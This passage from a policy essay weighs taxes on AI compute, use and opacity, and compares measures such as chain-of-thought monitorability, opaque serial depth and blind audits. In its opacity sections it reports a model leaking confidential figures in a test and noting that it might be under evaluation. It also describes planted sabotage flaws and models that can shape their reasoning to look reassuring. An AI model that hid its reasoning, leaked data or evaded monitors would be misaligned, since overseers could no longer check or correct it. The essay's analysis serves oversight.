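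AI companies already count tokens to bill for them, so a tax on tokens sold would be simple to administer, but it would not cover training. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic's computing bill for half a year was $8.9 billion, most of it for research and development and less than a third for serving customers. A tax on customers' tokens would have left about $6 billion of that computing untaxed. It would still discourage training a little, because developers hope to recover the cost of training through later sales. But a developer that trained a dangerous model and kept it for its own use would pay no tax.

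### The House bill and the tax on calls

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Greg Casar and Valerie Foushee introduced the token tax bill in 2026. As Osmonbekov describes it, a major AI company would owe 2 per cent of the value of its tokens or 3 per cent of its revenue from AI services and certain dealings with affiliated companies, whichever is more. Those rates apply while unemployment is 5 per cent or less and increase as it rises above that level.

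If a company's tokens are worth what customers pay for them, say $10 billion, the token charge is $200 million and the revenue charge is $300 million, so the company pays the revenue charge. For most sellers, the "token tax" would probably be a tax on revenue, because the token charge is larger only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue, as they might be at a company that gives much of its service away.

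The unemployment trigger suits a bill meant to pay for jobs, but it ties the rate to the labour market, which no developer can change by redesigning a model. The bill would barely affect the choice of design. If an opaque model brings in $100 million of revenue and an interpretable one $90 million, the 3 per cent charge is $3 million on the first and $2.7 million on the second. Saving $300,000 in tax would rarely persuade a developer to give up $10 million in revenue.

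A usage tax could instead target dangerous uses. Brian Slesinsky, writing when GPT-4 was the leading model, proposed a small charge on each request that a program sends to a language model. A model that chats with a person does nothing between messages, so the person has time to think and can always stop. Slesinsky was more worried about programs that call a model repeatedly with nobody watching, and wanted to make such loops more expensive.

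The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied, in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, that a flat charge per call would push developers towards the most powerful models, because those get the most out of each call. Suppose a small model needs 20 calls to finish a task, at 0.1 cents each, and a large one needs one call at 5 cents. Without a tax, the small model is cheaper, at 2 cents. With a tax of 1 cent a call, the small model costs 22 cents and the large one costs 6. Mowshowitz would make any tax on use proportional to the computing involved, which removes this distortion.

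Mowshowitz also raised objections that a better tax base would not resolve. No outsider bills a company for calls to its own model, and a tax authority works far too slowly to stop a program that is already out of control. Slesinsky's target has also become less clear since then. AI agents now call a model many times during ordinary work, so the tax would mostly fall on people writing software. Mowshowitz preferred to tax training runs, at a rate that rises faster than the size of the model, partly because a large run is easier to find than a stray call.

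### A formula based on parameters and data

One detailed proposal for taxing training goes by the name of a "data tax", although it depends on the size of the model as well as the amount of data. In its simplest form, the fee is

parameters × bytes of training data × rate − exemption,

or zero if the result is negative. The parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and the rate varies with the type of data. To show how sharply the formula separates large models from small ones, the proposal sets the exemption at zero and picks a rate that produces a tax of $1 billion on a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text. At the same rate, a program that detects skin cancer, with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of images, owes 73 cents.

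A developer that trains an existing model further pays the fee on all the data used so far, minus the fee on the data already used to train it. Without this rule, developers could exploit the exemption by splitting up their training. With an exemption of $100 million, the developer of the large model should owe $900 million, but it could divide the training into ten equal steps, each with a fee of $100 million before the exemption, and owe nothing.

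For a standard language model, the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data is roughly proportional to the operations in one pass through the data. Taxing this product is therefore close to taxing training compute, but it leaves some extra gaps. A second pass through the same text doubles the compute without adding any bytes, and it is unclear how to count text that a model generates for its own training.

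The formula also taxes all models of a given size equally, just as a carbon tax applies the same rate to every tonne. This makes sense for carbon because a thousand drivers do about a thousand times as much damage as one, but catastrophic risk from AI probably doesn't add up this way. The first model at a new level of ability advances the whole field and the tenth changes much less, so a tax high enough for the first would be too high for the tenth.

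One suggested fix is a threshold that rises with the size of the largest existing model. Suppose that model is 100 units, and developers pay tax only on size above 30 per cent of the record. A developer that builds a 200-unit model pays on 170 units. The threshold then rises to 60, so a rival that copies the new model pays on 140. The pioneer's tax is only about a fifth higher than the imitator's, which is too small a gap to reflect the difference in risk. Setting the threshold at the full record would solve this, since the pioneer would pay on 100 units and the imitator on none.

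But the tax bill would then depend on who finished first, and developers often keep the size of their models secret. A company could start training expecting to set the record, then find at the end that a rival had beaten it by a week. California's law on advanced AI addresses this kind of uncertainty. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, officials reviewing the law's definitions must consider how far a developer can tell, before training begins, whether the law will apply to it.

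Imitators can also be dangerous, and may well do more harm than the pioneer if they let anyone download their models while the pioneer guards its own closely. A moving threshold based on size also fails when a developer reaches a new level of ability with a smaller model than the record-holder's, because that developer owes no tax.

### How well computing power tracks danger

Legislators already use training compute to decide which models deserve special attention. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations. California's law and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. California's heaviest duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to National Law Review. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence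 Act* (2025), the state's count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens what worked. A tax would need the same rule, since developers now do much of their work after the first stage of training.

A tax that began at California's threshold of 10^26 operations would have exempted most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of them had used fewer operations than that. These included models that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification relayed on LessWrong by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*.

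This problem affects California's law less than it would affect a tax, because a company becomes a "frontier developer" by training just one model above the threshold. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded 10^26 operations. If so, a tax on each model separately would apply to those two but not to Anthropic's other models.

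Outsiders had little chance of knowing any of this. Four days before Kaplan's disclosure, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a proposed threshold of 10^25 operations would burden smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks put leading models at about 10^27 operations. That may be right for the very largest, but Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. Some tax bills based on public estimates would therefore have been very wrong.

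A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as developers learn to do more with less computing. Researchers estimate how fast this happens by tracking the abilities of leading models over time, comparing them with the computing used in training, and attributing the rest of the improvement to better software, as Epoch AI's *capabilities index* describes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain at about sixfold a year. At that pace, if a model takes 10^26 operations to train today, developers could match it in about 15 months with a tenth as many, and California's threshold would have to fall to the European level to cover the new model.

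A tax with no threshold weakens just as quickly. At $1 per 10^18 operations, a model trained with 10^26 operations would owe $100 million. The table shows what later models of equal ability would owe, with a slower rate of progress for comparison.

| Years after the tax begins | Tax if efficiency improves sixfold a year | Tax if efficiency improves threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
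| 1 | $17 million | $33 million |
| 2 | $2.8 million | $11 million |
| 3 | $0.5 million | $3.7 million |

To keep the tax on a given ability constant at the faster pace, the legislature would have to multiply the rate by six every year. Legislators would struggle to do that, because agreeing on a budget takes them most of a year.

The sixfold figure is uncertain in both directions. If outsiders have overestimated the computing behind recent models, they have probably given computing too much credit for the improvement and software too little, so the true pace could be faster. But the pace may also differ between developers. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many new methods help large training runs far more than small ones. In an invented example, a technique makes a run of 10^20 operations only 1.1 times as efficient,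 but a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. Small developers may therefore catch up with last year's leaders more slowly than the table suggests.

Falling computing costs bring more developers over the threshold, as Orrick warns. The law could cover ordinary companies with large, wasteful models while missing companies whose efficient models have more dangerous abilities. Some legislators have proposed thresholds based on spending instead of computing operations. A Michigan bill described in Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on one model. Accountants can check spending more easily than operations, but better methods also reduce the cost of a given ability, so this threshold would also need regular revision.

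The R-squared test depends on how well computing power predicts harm, but all this concerns only how well it predicts ability. Computing power is probably a fair guide to ability among models built at about the same time with similar methods. That might justify a temporary surcharge on the largest training runs, but not a permanent tax on each operation.

Kaplan, whose models need little computing, still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A laboratory uses its chips for more than the final training run. It also runs experiments that never become products, and these are how it finds better methods. This is a reason to tax a company's research computing as a whole, and perhaps to tax some kinds of research more than others.

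### Taxing computing by its use

Dean and Larsen offer the most detailed plan for separating those kinds. Their aim is to let companies prove that they are slowing the development of more powerful AI. They do not propose a tax, but a tax could use the records their plan requires. Each company would log every job on its chips, with the chip-hours, the type of chip and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the log would also include the code and datasets. AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the work into "capabilities" (anything that helps make AI more capable) and everything else. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside the capabilities category. An independent auditor would check them.

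In their example of a company that is not slowing down, capabilities research uses 64 per cent of the computing power, serving customers 19 per cent and other research 4 per cent. The rest goes to smaller items such as idle chips and checks for misuse. Suppose the company spends $10 billion a year on computing and the government taxes the capabilities share at 10 per cent. The company would owe $640 million a year, and would save $10 million for each percentage point of computing it moved from capabilities to untaxed safety research.

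Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not be reliable enough if companies had a strong reason to cheat. With stronger auditing, they think the error could be held to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all the company's computing, an auditor could easily distinguish a capabilities share of 64 per cent from the 20 per cent in their example of a company that has slowed down. But the error would be larger than the 4 per cent that goes on other research, so if the company claimed to have doubled its safety work, the auditor could not be sure that it had done any more. In the tax example, the possible error is worth $60 million, which a treasury might tolerate in a bill of $640 million but which is far too much for a tax meant to reward small shifts towards safety.

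Dean and Larsen worry most about two loopholes. A company might have capabilities work done on computers its logs don't cover, or describe such work as something else. Neither requires an outright lie, since managers under pressure to reach a target may resolve every unclear case in their own favor. The logs also omit some information. Some customers have agreements under which the company does not keep their text, so an auditor can see how many tokens a job used but not what it was for. Dean and Larsen want companies eventually to report in a form that carries legal liability, such as their financial disclosures. A tax return would carry that liability, but the tax would also give companies a direct financial reason to misreport.

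Dean and Larsen's definition of capabilities could put interpretability research in the heavily taxed category, because it includes all work that makes AI more capable, even if the work also makes AI safer. Suppose a research team builds a tool that shows why a model makes mistakes. Engineers can use the same tool to fix the mistakes and make the model more capable, so the team's computing would be taxed heavily. Exempting interpretability research would protect the team, but it would also give every other team a reason to describe its work as interpretability research.

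Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* breaks down the company's own computing, and the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. Safety work took about 6 per cent of its research computing in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research done mainly by AI took about 12 per cent. The safety share is close to that in Dean and Larsen's example, where 4 of the 68 percentage points devoted to research go to work outside capabilities.

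These figures show that a large developer can sort its computing by purpose, at least roughly and for its own reasons. A tax would make the sorting much more contentious. A company that spends $6 billion a year on research computing and pays 10 per cent on everything except safety would save $36 million by raising its reported safety share from 6 to 12 per cent. The tax would also have to be calculated over the whole year, because safety's share in any one week depends heavily on whether a large training run is under way.

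## Taxing opacity: what could be measured

A tax on computing power is the same for two equally large models, even if people understand one and nobody understands the other. A tax on opacity would apply to the lack of understanding itself, but regulators would need a way to measure it as a number.

That number should meet five criteria: officials can observe it, an outsider can verify it, the developer can lower it by changing the system, it tracks harm, and it is hard to fake. Litres of petrol meet all five. The pump meters them, an inspector can check the meter against the fuel company's deliveries, a driver can burn less, each litre releases about the same amount of carbon dioxide, and faking the reading would require hiding large amounts of fuel.

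Two assessors should also get nearly the same number for the same model, or the tax bill will depend on who did the assessment. Because a tax differential compares two designs, a given number has to represent the same degree of opacity in both. No measure of opacity meets these requirements as well as a measure of petrol does, but some come much closer than others.

### Disclosure scores

The easiest scores to obtain are those researchers already publish. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) gave AI developers one point for each "yes" on 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company discloses the size of its model. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025), reported that the average had fallen from 58 in 2024 to 40. If a government had charged $1 million for each missing point, the average developer's bill would have risen from $42 million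 to $60 million.

Assessors would probably agree on most answers, because the questions are specific and the evidence is public. The score also works for any design. But it measures secrecy much more than opacity. Wan found that companies that prepare their own transparency reports score above average, so a developer could probably cut its tax by writing more documents. Confirming that a company has published a figure is also easier than confirming that the figure is right. A disclosure score could therefore support a fee for missing disclosures, but not a tax on opacity.

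### How much of a model researchers can explain

A more direct approach would tax the share of a model that interpretability research cannot explain. Internally, a language model represents each piece of text as a list of thousands of numbers. One popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a separate neural network that rewrites this list as a sum of a few patterns from a very large dictionary. Researchers hope each pattern stands for something people would recognise, such as legal language or a spelling mistake.

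Researchers cannot check the patterns against the concepts the model really uses, because nobody knows what those concepts are. They rely on substitute scores, and *SAEBench* (2025) is the standard collection. One of its scores measures how accurately a simple classifier can predict, say, a person's profession from just one or a few of the patterns.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited this collection by running each of six evaluations five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random numbers. The most stable scores varied by about 0.2 per cent. One of the least stable averaged 0.094, and two results had to differ by 0.083 before the difference could be distinguished from chance. That score and one other also tended to get worse as the autoencoder received more training, even though training should improve it.

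Two assessors who used the same stable score would therefore agree, but they might disagree if they used different scores. When Chanin compared autoencoders of very different types, the rankings from different scores had an average correlation of 0.44, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. For similar autoencoders, the correlation was 0.08.

Other researchers start from something the model does and look for the parts responsible. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark for this. A researcher picks out a "circuit", a small set of the model's internal connections, and replaces the activity everywhere else with activity from a different question. If the model still behaves as before, the circuit explains the behaviour. Suppose the intact model scores the right answer 10 points above the wrong one. That gap falls to 2 points when everything is replaced,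 but only to 8 when the circuit is left intact. The circuit has recovered 6 of the 8 points lost, so its faithfulness is 0.75.

The benchmark repeats this for circuits of many sizes, starting at 0.1 per cent of the connections, and averages how far faithfulness is from 1. A perfect score is 0, and random circuits score about 0.7. On Llama-3.1 8B, a fairly small model from Meta, the best method scored 0.00 on arithmetic and 0.18 on harder school science questions. Scores depend heavily on the method. On the easier science questions, two variants of one technique scored 0.11 and 0.30 on the same model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a later competition that used the same benchmark. One new method scored 0.01 on arithmetic with Llama but 0.45 on simple multiple-choice questions, where an older method had scored 0.09.

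Both benchmarks were built to rank tools, and using them to tax models would have odd results. If a university published a better method, every developer's bill would fall although no model had changed. The largest model in the second benchmark has 8 billion parameters, and Mueller and colleagues found that some of the more exact methods become too slow as models grow. A good explanation of how a model adds two-digit numbers would also be of little use to an inspector trying to judge whether the model would help a criminal. A tax on the unexplained share would encourage developers to explain whichever tasks were on the official list, as in the earlier example of safety engineers paid by a score.

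### How well written reasoning reveals what a model does

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they answer. People can read this text without special tools. Its monitorability is how well a reader, usually a second AI model, can use it to tell what the first model did.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, introduced the tests that OpenAI now uses. In one kind, researchers change a task, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the change affected the model's answer. In another, the monitor has to identify the steps the model took, such as which theorem it used. In the third, it has to predict some property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task. The score is the share of positive cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases that it correctly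 clears, so a monitor that flags everything scores 0. A monitor that catches 80 per cent of the cheating and clears 90 per cent of the honest work scores 0.72.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported that Astra's reasoning was less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most reasoning lengths. The main reason was that Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. When OpenAI compared passages of equal length, much of the gap closed, though not on every test. A tax assessor who compared the two models at their medium effort setting would therefore find a much larger difference than one who compared long passages. To get the same number, assessors would have to agree on the tasks, the effort setting, the length of the reasoning and the model that acts as monitor.

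Even then, the scores would need interpretation. In one of OpenAI's tests, most of Astra's apparent failures were disagreements between the monitor and the grader, for example over which file operation had needed the user's permission. In another, the monitor saw only the models' actions. Astra scored better than Sol on that test because it was worse at hiding the confidential figures it was leaking, so a tax based on the score would have rewarded poor concealment.

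Astra also complicates the idea that more opaque models are more dangerous. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary published the same day, described the model as harder to monitor but better aligned, meaning it more often did what its developers intended. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. A tax on low monitorability would therefore have been higher for the model that appeared to behave better. However, the findings may be connected, since a model that reveals less of its reasoning could receive fewer flags for the same conduct. Such a tax would make more sense as a charge for weakening the evidence about a model's behaviour than as a charge for bad behaviour.

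Developers can probably raise the score, since *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a way to train models for monitorability. But some of the improvement could be cosmetic. OpenAI measured how often its models could follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For passages of about 1,000 tokens, the success rate was 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5, 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9 per cent for Astra. A model with that much control over its reasoning could learn to make it look reassuring.

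The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) advises developers, where appropriate, not to train a model's chain of thought for any purpose except improving its answers and actions. The Forum, an industry body, does not even recommend publishing the chain of thought, because companies might then want to tidy it up. A tax of tens of millions of dollars would give them a much stronger reason to tidy it.

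Outsiders cannot yet verify much of this. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators that developers should publish and reports that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind covers all four.

### Opaque serial depth

Because testing a model's behaviour has problems, some researchers have instead calculated how much hidden reasoning its design would allow. Most language models are transformers, which pass text through a fixed stack of layers each time they produce a token. If a transformer needs a longer chain of reasoning than one pass allows, it must write down a token and read it back. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes measuring the longest chain of arithmetic steps a model can carry out between one readable point and the next.

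Operations that can happen side by side count as one step. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but only three steps, because a computer can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then the last pair. For a standard transformer, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula:

depth = layers × (4 × log₂ width + log₂ text length + 17)

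The width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. A model with 60 layers and a width of 4,096, processing a text of 131,072 tokens, has a depth of 60 × (48 + 17 + 17), or 4,920. Doubling the length of the text adds only 60. Running all the layers twice before each token doubles the depth to 9,840. If the model fed its internal numbers back into itself 1,000 times without producing anything readable, its depth would be about 4.9 million.

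This depth has advantages as a tax base. Anyone who knows the design can calculate it before training starts, so a developer would know the tax in time to choose a different design. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a program that calculates it in a few seconds. The program overestimates somewhat, giving 14,856 for the largest Gemma 3 model, while a careful calculation by hand gives 11,662. But if everyone has to use the same program, two assessors will get the same answer.

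A tax on opacity would require agreement on what counts as readable, and that decision could greatly change the amount owed. Google's DiffusionGemma drafts a whole block of text at once, then revises it up to 48 times, passing both ordinary words and lists of numbers from one revision to the next. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026), the model's depth is 608,016 if nobody can read those lists, or 28.6 times that of the ordinary Gemma 4 model on which Google based it. If people can read them, the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of Gemma 4. A tax of $1,000 per unit of depth would therefore be about $608 million if the lists count as unreadable and $24 million if they count as readable.

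Engels and colleagues argue for the lower figure. They replaced each list with a handful of likely words, and the model performed just as well, which suggests that the lists contained little else that mattered. Sheffield and colleagues class the same model as deep. Under their rule, a point counts as readable only if the model learned to produce human-readable material there, has gained no new kinds of output since, and does not use the words as code for something else. They doubt that tools for reading a model's internal numbers will keep working as well as models grow. Lawmakers could base a tax on either position, but they would have to choose one before the first returns were due.

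Depth also gives some strange results for ordinary models. The program assigns 21,235 to a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters and only 13,750 to one with 31 billion, so a tax proportional to depth would charge the smaller model about 54 per cent more. Sheffield and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, has a high depth because of long chains of very light computation, which they consider a flaw in their definition. Small differences in depth therefore probably mean little, though very large ones are hard to dismiss. Sheffield and colleagues calculate that no openly available model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000.

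By design, most training does not affect the measure. If training turned a model's written reasoning into gibberish, the model's depth would stay the same. Astra may be an example of what the measure misses. OpenAI's chief scientist put the depth of Astra's computation within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and OpenAI is "quite confident" that design changes did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues think a deeper design may still have contributed to the overall fall in monitorability. If OpenAI is right, a tax on depth would have missed much of the change.

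### A surcharge on hidden reasoning

If only large differences in depth are meaningful, a legislature could skip the measurement and put a fixed surcharge on models that reason in hidden numerical states. In Coconut, a research method from Meta, for example, the model feeds its internal list of numbers straight back into its first layer instead of choosing a word at each step. An inspector would only have to check whether a model does this, and most experts would agree on the answer.

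Other designs are harder to classify. In September, Fortune (2026) covered reports that Astra was a "looped" transformer, which passes each token through the same block of layers several times. A 60-layer block that runs twice is about as deep as an ordinary stack of 120 layers, but a surcharge on loops would apply only to the looped model. Mamba, another design, carries hidden numbers from one token to the next, yet Sheffield and colleagues count it as only moderately deeper than a transformer because a computer could do most of the same calculation in parallel. A surcharge would handle these cases better if it applied to models above a stated depth, set far beyond that of any ordinary model, rather than to a list of named techniques.

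The industry already accepts some of the rationale for such a surcharge. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers, other things being equal, prefer designs that have to reason in text until interpretability tools can offer similar insight. But other things may not stay equal. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, from the think tank IAPS, points out that hidden reasoning might give similar performance at lower cost. Each company might then switch for fear that its rivals would, even if all of them preferred readable models. The saving a company would give up by keeping its models readable is a safety cost gap, and the surcharge would have to exceed it.

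Some people would rather judge a model by its test results than by its design. In the forum discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* ("neuralese" is a nickname for hidden reasoning), one commenter replied that tests alone would make models look safer than they are, and suggested combining tests with design criteria. A tax could do this by applying the surcharge to any very deep design and refunding it if outside tests showed that people could read the hidden states. DiffusionGemma might well qualify for the refund, since Engels and colleagues found it about as monitorable as Gemma 4. The developer would have to prove that its model was readable, which is reasonable because it has the best access to the evidence.

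### Blind audits

In a blind audit, one team secretly trains a flaw into a model, such as a habit of sabotaging certain tasks, and a second team tries to find it. The score is the share of planted flaws that the second team finds. Opacity matters because it makes hidden flaws hard to find, and this score measures that difficulty more directly than any other measure does.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests using audits of this kind to compare designs. Under its demanding standard for success, investigators should be able to describe what the model does wrong, the motive behind it, what triggers it and what sort of training caused it. The planted flaws should also be at least as hard to find as those in real products, which the organisation concedes may be difficult to achieve.

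The result depends heavily on the assessor. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a 2025 exercise at Anthropic in which four teams investigated a model that had learned a hidden objective. Three teams found it. The fourth did not, and it was the only one without access to the model's internal numbers and training data. If this had been a tax assessment, three assessors would have passed the model and one would have failed it.

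Planting more flaws would make the score more precise, but only slowly. If investigators find 14 out of 20, the rate is 70 per cent, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 85 per cent. Narrowing that range to about 10 points would take more than 300 planted flaws. The method can compare different designs in principle, since an outsider could try to plant the same flaws in each, though the same training may hide a flaw better in one model than in another. Cheating would be fairly hard if outsiders chose the flaws, but developers would have an incentive to choose easy ones.

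### How the measures compare

| Measure | Officials can observe it | Outsiders can verify it | Developer can lower its opacity score | Tracks harm | Costly to fake | Two assessors would agree | Compares different designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure score | Yes | Yes | Yes, by publishing more | Weakly | No | Mostly | Yes |
| Share explained by tools | Mainly in small models | With access to the model | Partly, but so can outside researchers | Unknown | Doubtful | Only with the same tool and score | Poorly |
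| Readability of written reasoning | Yes | With access to the reasoning | Yes | Partly | No | Only with fixed tests and monitor | Only if the models write their reasoning |
| Opaque serial depth | Yes | With access to the design or the staff | Yes | Partly | Fairly | Yes, once the law defines "readable" | Yes, for large differences |
| Surcharge on hidden reasoning | Yes | With access to the design or the staff | Yes | Partly | Fairly | In clear cases | Yes, except borderline designs |
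| Blind audit | Slowly | With deep access | Yes | Best of the six | Fairly, if outsiders plant the flaws | Not without many flaws | In principle |

The "tracks harm" column is based more on argument than on data, because there are almost no records of harm with which to grade these measures by R-squared. If a tax had to start soon, depth above a high threshold would probably be the best base, because the other measures either miss opacity or give numbers that a company could dispute for years. The tax could discourage a move to hidden reasoning, but it would give developers of ordinary transformers no reason to make them easier to understand.

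### The cost of forcing simplicity

Even with a perfect measure of opacity, a tax could do harm if it pushed companies towards systems that are easy to understand but make worse decisions. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) analyses a regulator overseeing a decision-maker, such as a lender, that uses a complex formula to predict who will repay. The regulator can learn only a limited amount about the formula, and the lender's aims differ from the regulator's. One option is to allow only formulas simple enough for the regulator to understand completely.

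The economists show that this is inefficient if the lender's aims are close enough to the regulator's and the best formula is complex enough. Suppose a simple formula makes mistakes that cost society $100,000 a year, and a complex one cuts that to $60,000 but lets the lender hide some unfair refusals. The complex formula is still better if those refusals do less than $40,000 of harm a year.

The regulator can often do better by allowing complex formulas and auditing them, but the type of audit matters. Many explanation tools summarise how a formula behaves on average, and an average can easily conceal what the lender wants to hide. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess favour audits that target areas where the lender's and regulator's interests diverge, such as racial disparities or excessive refusals, and support this with evidence from consumer lending.

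A tax is milder than a ban because a lender that gains enough from the complex formula can pay the tax and keep using it. But the argument still weighs against taxing opacity in lending, medical testing or hiring, where regulators know which harms to look for and can charge for those harms instead.

The most advanced AI models clearly meet the condition about complexity. No formula simple enough to understand completely can write software or hold a conversation, so requiring full transparency would amount to a ban. It is much less certain that these models meet the condition about aims. If a company racing its competitors accepts risks that the public would refuse, or a model pursues something its developer did not intend, the hidden harm could exceed any gain in performance. A targeted audit also requires the regulator to know where to look, so an opacity tax makes most sense for harms that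 nobody has thought to test for. Such harms are more likely in new general-purpose systems than in credit scoring.

### Who could do the measuring

Tax inspectors could read a disclosure score themselves, but every other measure requires access to something that companies keep secret. Measuring depth would require the least access. Redwood Research suggests that outsiders could verify it without seeing the design, by interviewing employees and giving them a confidential way to report false claims. The company would publish its model's depth as a multiple of an openly available model's depth. Redwood would include unreleased research models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, since a company might develop hidden reasoning internally long before selling it.

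Tests of behaviour need more access than outsiders have usually had. Before Astra's release, OpenAI gave the evaluation company Apollo Research three days with a near-final version, and for two of those days Apollo could read the model's reasoning at high volume. Apollo had not had that access to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare some of its results with an older model's. In about half of the samples at the highest effort setting, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence either way. A company facing a large tax bill could challenge its assessment for the same reasons.

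Access improved later in 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of the nonprofit evaluator METR much the same access as employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo, METR and the interpretability organisations Transluce and Goodfire would each work inside the company within an agreed scope. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

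People with this sort of access could calculate a model's depth, run a fixed set of monitorability tests and perhaps organise blind audits. To act as tax assessors, they would need a legal right to the evidence, because a company that offers access voluntarily could restrict it when the results would raise its tax. They would also need the same access at every company; otherwise a developer might pay more tax only because its assessors could see more. Redactions would be less of a problem, since a tax authority can examine confidential records without publishing them.

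A government could appoint and pay the assessors so that they would not depend on the companies they assess. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Astra before its release. But Faivre and Cen note that the technology for auditing AI is still immature and that governments struggle to compete with private companies for AI experts. Measuring depth for a few large developers might need only a small team, but regular blind audits of every major model would need far more specialists than any tax authority now employs.

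## Taxing by risk class

Assessors would have less to do under a tax by risk class than in a blind audit, because they would only have to sort AI systems into a few groups. Suppose a country taxed revenue from high-risk systems at 5 per cent, revenue from moderate-risk systems at 1 per cent, and the rest not at all. The developer of a product with annual sales of $20 million would owe $1 million, $200,000 or nothing, depending on the product's class. The developer would redesign a high-risk product to reach the moderate-risk class if that cost less than the $800,000 a year it would save in tax. Whether this made AI safer would depend on what moves a product from one class to another.

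### Classes based on use

Under the European Union's AI Act, a system's class depends mainly on its purpose. The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring. It places strict duties on high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or controlling critical infrastructure. Chatbots only have to meet transparency rules, and most other systems face few duties or none. General-purpose models are classed separately, based partly on training compute.

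Classes like these would help with the earlier problem of taxing film editing and power grids at the same rate, but they would do little to improve the design of systems within a class. A company that halved the errors in its hiring software, or made the software fully interpretable, would still owe the same tax because it would still be selling hiring software. It could avoid that tax mainly by leaving the market or by limiting the software to narrow procedural tasks, since the Act exempts some systems that do only those.

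The classes are also taking a long time to settle. The Act's bans have applied since February 2025, and the original deadline for most high-risk duties was August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending that deadline to December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026), the Commission was accepting comments until 23 June 2026, less than six weeks before the original deadline, on how to tell which systems are high-risk.

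Businesses have found it difficult to sort AI systems by risk. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), a study based on drafts of the law, put 18 per cent of a sample of AI systems in the high-risk class and 42 per cent in the low-risk class. The other 40 per cent were unclear, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18 to 58 per cent.

A newer study, the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, suggests that the final law is easier to apply. It classified the riskiest product of each of 628 German start-ups, using legal experts, a language model and manual checks, and reached no firm answer for 69 of them, or 11 per cent. Of the rest, about 48 per cent were low-risk, 26 per cent had only transparency duties and 25 per cent were high-risk. The high-risk share of all the start-ups was therefore between 23 per cent, if none of the unclear cases were high-risk, and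 34 per cent, if all of them were.

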